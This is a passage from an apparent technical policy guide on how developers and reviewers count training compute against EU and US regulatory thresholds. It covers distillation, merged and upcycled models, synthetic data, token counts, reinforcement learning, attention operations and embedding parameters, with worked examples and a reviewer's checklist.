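The second and third rows differ only in the forward passes that served both models. Meta would have run these passes for Behemoth even if Maverick had never existed, and they are part of training a teacher, whose training compute the Commission excludes. But they also produced Maverick's training signal, and they would probably have counted if Meta had run them separately. Excluding them fits the Commission's wording better, but I don't expect every regulator to accept it.

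A developer can lower a student model's reported compute by training the teacher at the same time on the same data. This saves real computation, so it isn't evidence of bad faith. A reviewer can check for this by asking for the training schedule and the share of the student's tokens that needed a separate teacher pass.

### Models built from existing weights

A base checkpoint is a set of already trained weights from which further training starts. Suppose a developer starts with a checkpoint that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train it further. The reported figure is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if it includes the checkpoint's training and 2 × 10^24 FLOP if it doesn't.

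The European Commission counts the compute used to train the checkpoint a model starts from. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its public database of models, describes a similar practice, but Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. A reviewer comparing a developer's figure with the database may have to add the two columns first.

The Commission counts all 9 × 10^24 FLOP if the developer copies the old model's weights, but none of them if it trains a new model on the old one's outputs, a method called distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, discuss distillation alongside fine-tuning and model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model. Switching to distillation takes extra compute, since the developer has to train the new model's weights and run the old one.

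Developers can also combine trained models, either by averaging their weights, which is called merging, or by using them as the starting experts of a mixture-of-experts model. For ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined as experts, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest, which gives 10^25 FLOP. The Commission includes the training behind all the weights, which gives 10^26. If each model had taken 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP instead, the combined model would be just below the EU threshold under the first rule and at almost ten times the threshold under the second.

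Erben and colleagues argue that a model made by combining others mostly draws on abilities its parts already had, so adding up the parts' compute would exaggerate what it can do. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They know of no evidence that this would become common, and would revisit the rule if it did.

Under one proposal, a developer who merges models by averaging their weights adds up all the compute but counts any shared part once, while a developer who combines them as experts counts only the largest. Suppose a developer trains a base model for 8 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three copies, and specialises each for another 10^24. Averaging the three gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while using them as experts gives 9 × 10^24. It is hard to see why the second model should fall below a 10^25 threshold when the developer carried out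 the same operations for both.

Counting each operation once is the better rule for both. It follows from defining training compute as the operations carried out, and a reviewer can apply it without judging how much each part contributed. It also avoids the opposite mistake of adding three totals of 9 × 10^24, which would count the base three times. In "upcycling", where a developer copies one trained model to create all the experts, the original also counts once.

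A provider in the EU can still raise the objection about capability when contesting the presumption of systemic risk, but the definition in the three US states does not allow for it.

Models that merely work side by side have separate training compute figures. For example, the Frontier Model Forum treats a chat model and a separate safety filter as two models unless the developer has trained them together.

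### Publishing a dataset or a checkpoint

The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is a good reason to excuse a developer that collected the text from the web, but it doesn't apply to a developer that generated the text itself and knows where it came from. The exclusion covers both, and the Commission sets no rule on who must have published the data or when.

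In the earlier example, the developer generated ten trillion tokens and trained on one trillion. If it publishes that one trillion, all 4 × 10^24 FLOP of generation appear to drop out of the total, including the work on the nine trillion unpublished tokens. The figure falls from 1.3 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 although the model is the same. Competitors get the data for free, which will deter many companies from publishing, but a developer that already publishes its datasets loses nothing. A reviewer should check whether the published data is the data the developer used, and whether it was public before training or only appeared once the total approached the threshold.

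Publishing a checkpoint does not have this effect in the EU, because the Commission makes no exception for public weights. Casper and colleagues exempt both datasets and checkpoints if the developer got them free from others, partly because the compute behind them is often impossible to trace. They also argue that anyone can use an open resource, so it sets a floor for what is widely available.

To stop developers from publishing half-finished work just to exclude its compute, they suggest still counting a developer's own recent open releases, such as those made within six months before development of the new model begins. They define "developer" to include companies in a formal partnership, so two partners could not avoid the rule by passing a checkpoint between them.

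Six months is a long wait in AI, so the rule would discourage most attempts. Its weakness is that the developer can influence the date on which development begins, since research on one model often runs into the next. Counting a developer's own releases regardless of age would be simpler, because the developer already has the records, but it would treat a company that built on its own two-year-old open model more harshly than a competitor that built on the same model. The six-month limit is a reasonable compromise if the developer has to document the start date.

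### Abandoned branches and experiments

A test run with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data takes only 1% of the full run's compute. Counting twenty such runs for the invented model would add 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the 6ND figure to 1.08 × 10^25.

The European Commission leaves experiments out of a model's compute count if they help the model only through what people learn from them. The April draft had instead excluded research, test runs and tuning done before the large pre-training run. The final version is harder to exploit, because developers can no longer take an activity out of the count by doing it earlier.

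The new test still leaves some cases unclear. The Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded samples, but not the compute used in failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer throws away. A developer could generate data in many small batches, drop the worst batches whole and call each one a failed experiment. If the developer used the same process for every batch and then chose among them, the dropped batches look much more like discarded samples. That pattern should be visible in the generation logs.

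A similar question arises when a developer trains five full-sized models with different settings and releases the best. Casper and colleagues would count all five, while the Forum and the JRC study would count only one. The Commission's reasoning about the 100 samples seems to support counting all five, since the developer needed them to find the best. But its exclusion for lessons learnt could cover the other four, so it is unclear from the text whether they count.

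Abandoned stretches of the main run are more common. If three of the 30 days in the invented run went wrong and the developer returned to an earlier checkpoint, leaving out those days would lower the hardware-based figure from 1.04 × 10^25 to 9.4 × 10^24. The Forum's principles allow the subtraction, and the Commission's general rule probably does too, because the lost days added nothing to the final weights. The developer should be able to show which checkpoint it went back to and when.

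Sources disagree about whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues exempt it so that developers aren't penalised for work such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. They would require a justification that an auditor can check, because developers may label ordinary improvements as safety work. Erben and colleagues advise against an exemption because safety training can also make a model more capable. The Commission counts safety training but not safety testing, which is easier to apply because a reviewer only has to ask whether the work changed the model.

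### How wide the boundary should be

The best argument for a wide boundary is that developers will otherwise move work to wherever it isn't counted. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported a direct cost of under $6 million. That sum excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, which had served as a teacher for V3. Adding the two totals would count the training of V3's base checkpoint twice, because DeepSeek built R1 from that checkpoint. Still, the example shows that a narrow figure may omit much of what gave a model its abilities.

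A narrow boundary, which counts only the compute used to update the model's own parameters, is easier to check because one company's logs are enough. Counting a teacher model's compute as well may require figures that another company has never published. Even with full records, Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of a teacher's compute a student has benefited from.

Simple ways of assigning the teacher's compute to its students don't work well. If each student's figure includes the teacher's full total, a small model that learned a little from Behemoth is assigned the same 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP as one that learned a great deal. If the students split the total equally, each new student lowers the figure for the rest. A developer with six students the size of Maverick, each at about 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP, could then bring them all under the EU threshold by training a seventh,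 which would lower each figure to about 9.6 × 10^24.

The Commission's exclusion of teacher training is therefore defensible, but it would be safer if developers had to report the teacher's compute separately alongside the student's. For Maverick, a reviewer would see 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the model and 5.2 × 10^25 for its teacher. A gap that large would be a good reason for the Commission to test the student's capabilities and consider designating it.

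## Counting the training tokens

Once a developer has decided which computation to count, they need a token count, D, to use the architecture-based method. The estimate, 6ND, is proportional to D, so halving the token count halves the compute figure. But "training tokens" can mean the tokens in the dataset, the tokens the model processed, or only the tokens it learned to predict, and these counts can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

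### Unique tokens and tokens processed

Developers often train on the same data for more than one full pass, or epoch. The European Commission's annex gives the extreme example of a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. The model processed about 10 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. Using only the 61 billion unique tokens as D gives about 10^21 FLOP, or about 1% of that threshold.

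Under the Commission's formula, a token counts each time the model trains on it, because processing it takes as much computation the hundredth time as the first. A developer that repeats its data but reports only the number of unique tokens is therefore not following the formula.

Dataset size can also overstate the number of tokens used in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute collected a pool of 9 trillion tokens, drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion from it, and stopped the first stage of training the 32-billion-parameter model at 5.5 trillion. For these three counts, 6ND gives 1.7 × 10^24, 1.14 × 10^24 and 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, and only the last figure describes the run. A company that modifies such a model and wants a high compute figure for the original might use the pool size.

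### Stages missing from the headline total

A developer's advertised token count often covers only pre-training. The table below gives estimates for the later stages of the same Olmo model, based on the settings that Ettinger and colleagues published.

| Stage | Tokens processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion | 1.06 × 10^24 |
| Mid-training on higher-quality data, two runs | 200 billion | 3.8 × 10^22 |
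| Training on long documents | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10^22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers, two runs | 90 billion | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| Preference training on pairs of answers | Under 3.3 billion | Under 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, first release | 11 billion | 2.9 × 10^21 |

The later stages make up about 7% of the total. Leaving them out contradicts both the AI Act's recital and California's definition, which include fine-tuning.

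Adding up the published stage sizes would still miss some tokens. The mid-training mix has 100 billion tokens, but the developers trained on that amount twice in parallel and merged the results. They also merged two fine-tuning runs. The Commission counts the training behind all merged weights, so both runs count at each stage. For fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues list 45.2 billion total tokens and two epochs, but they don't make clear whether the total includes the second epoch, and if it doesn't, the fine-tuning row doubles.

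Later stages can make up a much larger share of training compute when a developer starts from an existing checkpoint. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning account for about a third of the recorded chip-hours, and continued pre-training for nearly all the rest.

### Masked, padded and repeated tokens

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer usually wants the model to learn the answers and not the prompts, so the software ignores the model's predictions for prompt tokens when it measures the error. Engineers call this masking. The chips still process masked tokens because the model needs the prompt to predict the answer, and the backward pass also runs through the prompt because the prompt influenced the answer. A masked token therefore takes roughly the same six operations per parameter as any other, and the Commission's pass-counting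 formula includes it.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) includes masked tokens in its fine-tuning totals, while *R3L* (2026) counts only the tokens that the model generated. If the prompt is a 3,000-token document and the response is a 300-token summary, leaving out the prompt lowers the count by a factor of 11. The effect on the model's total is small if fine-tuning is only 1 or 2% of that total, as it was for Olmo.

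Padding is filler that brings short sequences up to the length of the others in a batch. Chips usually process it like any other token. The Commission doesn't mention padding. Its formula would include it, but its general rule covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which padding doesn't, so counting it and leaving it out are both defensible. Many developers avoid the problem by packing several documents into one sequence, as Ettinger and colleagues did for fine-tuning. Without packing, padding can add many tokens. The Olmo models' reasoning answers averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of about 32,000, so padding every answer to the limit would more than double the number of tokens processed.

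After a crash, the developer goes back to the last saved checkpoint and processes some tokens a second time. The developer can probably leave the lost operations out of the compute figure, as with other abandoned stretches of a run. A token count based on the final step number excludes them automatically, but a count of chip-hours normally includes them, as it does for Olmo's pre-training. This is one reason the two methods disagree.

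Counting tokens that were reprocessed after a failure usually changes the figure by a few per cent. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google's largest training job spent 97% of its time on useful progress, up from 85% with earlier models. The remaining 3 to 15% also includes time when the chips were idle, so the share of repeated tokens was lower. A reviewer should check that the developer treated every stage alike. For example, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* generally excludes retries from its chip-hours but includes startup and recovery for one stage.

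### Images and audio

A model that takes images first cuts each one into small squares called patches and turns them into tokens. Cutting an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives 4,096 patches. Some developers then merge these in groups of four, so the main model processes 1,024 tokens per image.

Suppose the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model also trained on a billion such images. At 1,024 tokens each, the images add about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to the 9 × 10^24 for text, which keeps the total under the EU threshold of 10^25. At 4,096 tokens each, they add about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts it over. The developer should use the number of tokens the main model processed, and count compute for the encoder, the smaller network that reads the patches, separately using its own parameters and tokens.

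Audio is similarly split into short slices called frames, each of which counts as a token. At 25 frames per second, an hour of speech is 90,000 tokens, while its transcript might have about 12,000. A developer that counts only the text breaks the general rule, because the chips processed the frames to train the model.

The Commission sets no rate for converting images or audio into tokens. For the one image model among its examples, it used the hardware-based method, which doesn't need a token count. It estimated about 10^23 FLOP from 200,000 chip-hours at an assumed 50% utilisation, without specifying the kind of utilisation.

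Multimodal models often contain a frozen part, which processes the data but doesn't learn from it. *Know, then Draw* (2026), on image generation, leaves the frozen part's forward pass out of its 6ND figure and describes the result as a proxy, not a measurement of the operations performed. The omission is fine for comparing experiments, but for the 10^25 threshold the developer should add two operations per frozen parameter per token, since the trained part depends on the frozen part's output.

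### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, software scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating an answer takes about 2N operations per token and training on it takes about 6N, as with any other text. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) uses this rule, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) also counts both generation and training.

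Some methods also run a frozen reference copy of the model, which adds another 2N per token according to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) lists scoring as a separate part of the compute budget because a developer may use a large model as the judge.

Developers often generate more answers than they train on. If all the answers to a problem get the same score, the model can't learn from comparing them, so many developers drop the whole group. Ettinger and colleagues explain that DAPO, a published training method, generates answers to three times as many prompts as each batch needs. If a developer trains on one answer in three, then for every three tokens generated it spends 6N FLOP on generation and 6N FLOP on training, so counting only the training halves the figure.

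Suppose the developer of the invented model adds a reinforcement learning stage with 2 million problems. The model generates 64 answers to each problem, averaging 50,000 tokens each, and the developer trains it on 8 of them. The model generates 6.4 trillion tokens in total and is trained on 800 billion of them.

| What the developer counts | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Total with pre-training (FLOP) |
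|---|---|---|
| Training on the 8 kept answers | 4.8 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Generating and training on the 8 kept answers | 6.4 × 10^23 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating all 64 answers and training on 8 | 1.76 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 |

The last figure for this stage is 3.7 times the first, and it puts the model over the EU threshold. A reviewer can also overcount by applying 6ND to all 6.4 trillion generated tokens. This gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than double the correct figure, because 56 of the 64 answers never went through a backward pass.

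For the 10^25 threshold, only the last row fits the Commission's text, which counts discarded samples of private synthetic data, including the model's own answers. Many methods score each answer against the average of its group, so even the dropped answers helped determine what the model learned from the rest.

It is less clear what counts toward the 10^23 threshold, because for that threshold the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Under that wording, it is defensible to leave out the compute used to generate discarded answers, but harder to defend leaving out the compute used to generate the answers the model trained on, since the update could not have happened without them. California's SB 53 doesn't address whether compute used to generate answers counts.

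The number of trained-on tokens is a poor guide to how many the model generated. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) presents a method that typically reaches results comparable to DAPO's with 30% of the generated answers. That saves computation, so a developer using it should report a lower figure. The number of prompts is an even worse guide. Olmo's first release used 96,000 prompts of at most 2,048 tokens each, or under 0.2 billion tokens in total, but the model trained on about 11 billion tokens of answers.

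### How much reinforcement learning adds

The Olmo estimate uses the published settings of 750 steps, 128 prompts per step, 8 answers per prompt and 14,628 tokens per answer. At 8N FLOP per token, the total is 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.3% of pre-training. This excludes answers filtered out before training, which would add about 50% if they were filtered at the same rate as in DAPO.

Ettinger and colleagues then continued the run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1. Altogether, reinforcement learning took about 5,800 chip-days, or 14% of pre-training's 40,700. If the longer run kept the pace of the first, it took about 1.4% as many operations as pre-training. The two shares differ so much because generation leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. In one test, the developers measured a model FLOP utilisation (the model's own arithmetic as a share of the chip's peak) of about 1% during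 generation, compared with 41% in pre-training. A reviewer should therefore check whether a stated share refers to operations or chip time. In the experiments in *Selective Rollout* (2026), generation took about 95% of the elapsed time, but by the 2N and 6N rule it accounts for a quarter of the operations when the developer trains on every answer.

Other models have used much more compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tests how best to split a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning in very small models. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million, although it may not keep rising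 at larger sizes.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has published the highest share of compute spent after the base model was trained. It built Composer 2 from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 with further pre-training and then large-scale reinforcement learning (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Its successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same checkpoint, and 85% of the total compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning (Cursor, *Introducing Composer 2.5*). Cursor doesn't give separate figures for the two or say whether the 85% is a share of operations. If it is, a figure for the base model alone would cover only 15% of the total, and Cursor's modification would have used more than five times the original model's compute, far above the EU's one-third threshold.

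### What to ask the developer for

A reviewer should ask for the number of tokens processed in each stage, along with the batch size, sequence length and number of steps. Multiplying the last three gives an independent token count. For example, Olmo's 5.5 trillion pre-training tokens, in batches of 8 million tokens, should take roughly 690,000 steps, and the training log should end near that number. The product includes masked tokens and padding but leaves out tokens from steps lost in a crash, unless the log counts every step the chips ran.

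For reinforcement learning, a token count calculated from the sequence length can be far off. Using the maximum answer length as the sequence length gives 25 billion tokens for Olmo's first release instead of 11 billion, and this count still leaves out every answer that the developers discarded. The reviewer needs both the number of tokens trained on and the number generated, which the developer can get from the generation servers' logs.

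| Count the developer used | Position under the Commission's rule for 10^25 | Record to request |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens | Contradicts it if data repeats | Number of epochs for each data source |
| Pre-training tokens only | Contradicts it if there were later stages | List of stages and merged runs |
| Unmasked tokens only | Contradicts it | Total tokens per batch, including prompts |
| Tokens without padding | Defensible | Share of padding in each stage |
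| Tokens without repeats after a crash | Probably defensible | Restart log |
| Text tokens only, for a multimodal model | Contradicts it | Tokens per image and per second of audio |
| Trained-on answers only | Contradicts it | Generated and trained-on tokens, separately |

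## Counting the operations per token in a dense model

Once the developer has settled the token count, they need the number of operations per token for the architecture-based method. 6ND uses six per parameter, which is close for a large dense model trained on short sequences. On very long sequences, it can miss more than half of the operations because it leaves out most of those in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it.

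### The attention term

The model represents each token as a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. In every layer, the chip compares the token with the others in its sequence, then mixes in information from the most relevant ones. Comparing two tokens means multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the products, which takes about two operations per unit of width. The mixing takes about two more. Both steps multiply values computed from the tokens, without using any parameters, so an estimate based only on the parameter count N omits these operations.

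That makes four operations per unit of width for each pair of tokens in the forward pass, and 12 with the backward pass. The fuller formula is

training FLOP per token ≈ 6N + 12 × L × d × S

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, d the width, and S the sequence length, meaning the number of tokens the model processes together during training. Multiplying by D, the number of training tokens, gives the total for the run.

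A language model predicts each token from earlier ones only, so the software masks about half of the token pairs. Counting only the unmasked half reduces the second term to 6 × L × d × S. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a code-writing model, derives both versions this way.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, as *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) confirms. Its 405 billion parameters account for 2.43 × 10^12 operations per token. At a sequence length of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 2.0 × 10^11 operations per token, or about 8% (4% if the attention count is halved). At 131,072 tokens, it adds 3.2 × 10^12, or about 134% (67% if halved).

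Attention's relative contribution depends on the ratio of the sequence length S to the width d. A typical layer has about 12d² parameters, so attention adds a fraction of roughly S/(6d) to the parameter term, or S/(12d) with the halving. An online guide, *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, assumes layers with more parameters for the same width and gets S/(8d) without the halving.

Attention takes a larger share of the compute in small models because they are narrower, so *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) keeps the attention term. For example, a model might have 20 layers, a width of 2,048 and about one billion parameters in those layers. At a context length of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 33% to its 6ND estimate, even with the halving. For 14 trillion training tokens, 6ND gives 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under the EU's lower threshold, and the fuller formula gives 1.13 × 10^23,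 which is over it.

### Whether to count the masked half

Suppose the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and a width of 10,240. The table shows its total for 15 trillion tokens, first with every sequence at 8,192 tokens and then with 5% of the tokens in sequences of 131,072.

| Count | All at 8,192 (FLOP) | 5% at 131,072 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
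| With half of the attention | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| With all of the attention | 1.02 × 10^25 | 1.11 × 10^25 |

In the first column, the halving alone decides whether the model is above the EU threshold of 10^25. Some attention software skips the masked pairs, so the halved figure is correct because the chips never carried out those operations. Other software calculates every pair and discards half of the results. For that software, the European Commission's definition of the architecture-based estimate supports the full figure because it counts the operations performed in each pass, but its general rule that providers count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities supports the halved one. A reviewer should ask which software the developer used and accept the halving if it skips the masked pairs.

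A developer can arrive at a 6 in the attention term without halving it. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) uses 6 × L × d × S because it counts the comparison step in full and leaves out the mixing step. For a language model, this gives the same result as halving. In an image encoder, every patch normally attends to every other patch, so nothing is masked and a 6 would be half the correct number.

The developer also has some discretion in choosing S. It should be the sequence length used in training, which can be far shorter than the advertised context window. If the developer packs several documents into one sequence and the software prevents attention between them, S should be the length of each document. Eight documents of 1,024 tokens packed into a sequence of 8,192 need only an eighth of the attention operations that one document of 8,192 tokens would. A developer can lower its figure by assuming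 this separation when the software didn't enforce it, so the reviewer should ask for the attention settings as well as the sequence length.

### Long sequences in a real training run

For the whole Llama 3.1 405B run, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 6ND and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. They estimate that about 5% of the training used sequences of 131,000 tokens and the rest used sequences of about 8,000. With those shares, the formula above gives about 4.07 × 10^25 if the attention term is halved and 4.35 × 10^25 if it is not, so they probably counted only half of the attention operations.

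Even the 5% is slightly too high, because only part of that data was at the full length. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens while raising the sequence length in six stages from 8K to 128K. Meta left the long sequences to the end because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the length. Other developers have the same incentive, which is the main reason 6ND works as well as it does for pre-training.

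Reinforcement learning on long answers weakens that reason. In the earlier example, the hypothetical model's answers averaged 50,000 tokens, and generating and training on them took 1.76 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of two and six operations per parameter. At that length, attention adds about 41% with the halving, which raises the stage to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total with pre-training rises from 1.08 × 10^25 to 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, not counting attention in pre-training. The halving is required for generation because later tokens don't exist yet when the model writes each token.

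Erben and colleagues recommend 6ND for most training phases, but a more detailed formula if developers come to train mainly on sequences longer than 100,000 tokens. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) still uses six operations per parameter for models with contexts extended to 128K. In a model with a width of 4,096, attention at that length would take at least 2.7 times as many operations as the parameters do.

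### The EU footnote on when 6ND applies

The European Commission's footnote on 6ND compares one-twelfth of the context length (S) with the number of parameters, probably by mistake. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compares it with the model's width (d). The twelve comes from the ratio S/12d and makes no sense in a comparison with the number of parameters.

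For Llama 3.1 405B, the two tests come out as follows.

| Sequence length | One-twelfth of it | Attention adds | Footnote: 405 billion parameters | Kaplan: width of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 683 | 4 to 8% | Passes | Passes, 24 times larger |
| 131,072 | 10,923 | 67 to 134% | Passes | Passes, 1.5 times larger |
| 1,000,000 | 83,333 | 510 to 1,020% | Passes | Fails |

Read literally, the footnote allows 6ND at any context length in use. With a context of a million tokens, 6ND would count at most a sixth of Llama's operations, yet the model would still meet the footnote's condition by a factor of nearly five million.

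A developer shouldn't rely on this, because the footnote also says it is meant to ensure that the context-dependent part is negligible, and the estimate must still be accurate to within 30%. For a model shaped like Llama 3.1 405B, a 6ND figure falls outside that margin once the average sequence length, weighted by tokens, passes about 59,000 with the halving or 29,000 without. A developer with training logs would know whether its training run passed that length.

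Replacing "number of parameters" with "width" would correct the slip, but the test would still be too weak if a model could pass it narrowly. When the width is exactly one-twelfth of the context, attention takes as many operations as all the parameters, even with the halving. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore attention because most of their models were far wider than one-twelfth of the context. A safer test would require the average training sequence to be no longer than the model's width. In a typical model, this keeps the omission to about 8% with the halving and 17% without.

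### Embedding tables and the output layer

Every language model has an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. In the forward pass, the software only looks up each token's row, so Epoch AI counts no operations for this step. The output layer is often the same size, but the chip has to multiply by the whole table to score every possible next token. Some models use one table for both steps, and others use two.

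Kaplan and colleagues left both out of N, while the European Commission uses the total number of parameters. For a large model it hardly matters. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each table in Llama 3.1 405B would have about 2.1 billion parameters, or 0.5% of the model. In the small model described earlier, the same vocabulary takes 262 million parameters per table, and the choice moves the 6ND figure across the EU's lower threshold:

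- layers only, as in Kaplan's count: 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP
- layers and output layer: 1.07 × 10^23 FLOP
- all parameters, with two separate tables: 1.29 × 10^23 FLOP

The middle figure best matches the work the chips did for the parameters. A developer that reports the first figure can cite the paper behind the Commission's formula but departs from the formula itself, which specifies total parameters. Reporting the middle figure for a model with two tables also departs from the formula, but this is justified because the Commission accepts any sufficiently accurate method.

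This detail once changed a scientific conclusion about how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best size grows as compute to the power 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found a power of 0.50 in the Chinchilla study, named after its main model. With ten times the compute, a developer following the first result would train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times the data, while one following the second would increase both by 3.2 times. Developers followed the first result for some years and built models that were too large for the data they had.

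*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Pearce and Song applied the Chinchilla study's fitted formula to models as small as Kaplan's, left out the embedding parameters, and got a power of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs twice, getting 0.49 with all parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings.

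In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found a smaller role for the counting convention, which explains a little under half of the gap in their experiments. Using more than 900 training runs, they first reproduced Kaplan's method and got a power of about 0.85. Counting the output layer lowered it to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, an initial period of smaller updates that was too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the training settings for each model size accounted for most of the remaining change.

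Both studies agree that leaving out the output layer mattered. It lowered the count by roughly 10% for Porian and colleagues' larger models and 90% for their smallest. An error of the same percentage for every model would have cancelled out of the comparison. A reviewer therefore can't assume that two figures are comparable just because both developers used 6ND, as the developers must also have defined N the same way.

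### Frozen parameters, encoders and extra heads

A frozen parameter, which training leaves unchanged, still takes two operations per token in the forward pass. If there are trainable parameters earlier in the model, the chip must also pass the error back through the frozen part to reach them, which takes two more. In that case, it skips only the last two of the usual six operations, which would calculate how to change the frozen parameter.

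Erben and colleagues use this count of four for all frozen parameters. It suits models adapted by adding small trainable pieces throughout their layers. If a company adds one billion trainable parameters to the 100-billion-parameter model and trains on a trillion tokens, their formula gives 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting only the trainable parameters gives 6 × 10^21, about 68 times less, which would badly distort the EU's one-third test for modified models. Four is too high for a frozen image encoder at the front of a model, which needs only two operations per parameter because no trainable parameters come before it and the backward pass can stop when it reaches the encoder.

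Encoders for images and audio usually add little compute. A trainable encoder with one billion parameters that reads a billion images, each split into 4,096 patches, takes about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP for its parameters, or 0.3% of the hypothetical model's 9 × 10^24. If the developer trained the encoder beforehand, that compute also counts under the Commission's rule on existing weights.

Some developers train a model with extra heads that predict tokens further ahead, and may remove these heads before release. The published parameter count may then leave them out. For the hypothetical model, one such head with a single layer of its own and another pass through an output layer for a 128,000-token vocabulary would add about 2.6% to the operations per token. These operations should count even if the released model doesn't contain the head, because the head helps to train the rest of the model.

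### Recomputed activations and optimiser steps

The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass uses. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recalculate them when needed. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, the count rises from six operations per parameter to eight, as the guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* explains. For the hypothetical model, that would raise the total from 9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

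The European Commission lists recomputation among the items that providers need not include. The exclusion is sensible, because two developers could train identical models and report compute figures that differ by a third only because one had less memory. But the exclusion is optional. A company that modifies another developer's model could include recomputation in the original model's figure to raise the one-third limit, and leave it out of its own figure. A reviewer should insist that both figures treat recomputation the same way. An architecture-based figure normally excludes recomputation automatically, while a hardware-based one may include it, depending on the kind of utilisation used in the calculation.

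An estimate can leave out the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters after each batch. At 20 operations per parameter and 8 million tokens per batch, it adds less than a millionth to the total. Newer optimisers that multiply whole matrices at every step need more operations, but they still add less than 1% for a model with a width of 10,240 and the same batch size.

### One operation or two

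Some papers count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, which halves the figure. This is the most common source of factor-of-two discrepancies between papers, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*. For example, *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a study of how models search for answers, counts one operation per parameter in the forward pass, where 6ND assumes two. This does no harm when researchers only compare their own models with each other, but it would be a serious error when comparing a model against a legal threshold, because the Commission's formula already includes the factor of two.

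Software that counts operations automatically can make the same error and others. Epoch AI warns that such tools can be very inaccurate and ignore operations they weren't programmed to recognise. *Attention-Driven Training-Free Efficiency Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that THOP, a widely used tool, left out attention operations in an image generator. The researchers noticed because the count rose only in proportion to the number of image tokens, when attention should have made it rise faster. A reviewer can ask the developer to repeat this test by doubling the sequence length, since the count per sequence will exactly double if attention is missing.

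### Checking a reported figure

For a large dense model, 6ND is good enough if the average training sequence is no longer than the model's width and the result is below about 80% of the nearest threshold. Closer to the threshold, the developer should add the attention term and state whether they halved that term. With longer sequences or a small model, 6ND can understate the total too much to be usable.

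A reader can quickly find out what a developer counted by dividing the reported figure by N × D, where N is the total parameter count and D counts all tokens processed in training.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 2 | Forward pass only |
| About 3 | Each multiply-add pair counted as one operation |
| About 4 | Most parameters frozen |
| 6 | 6ND |
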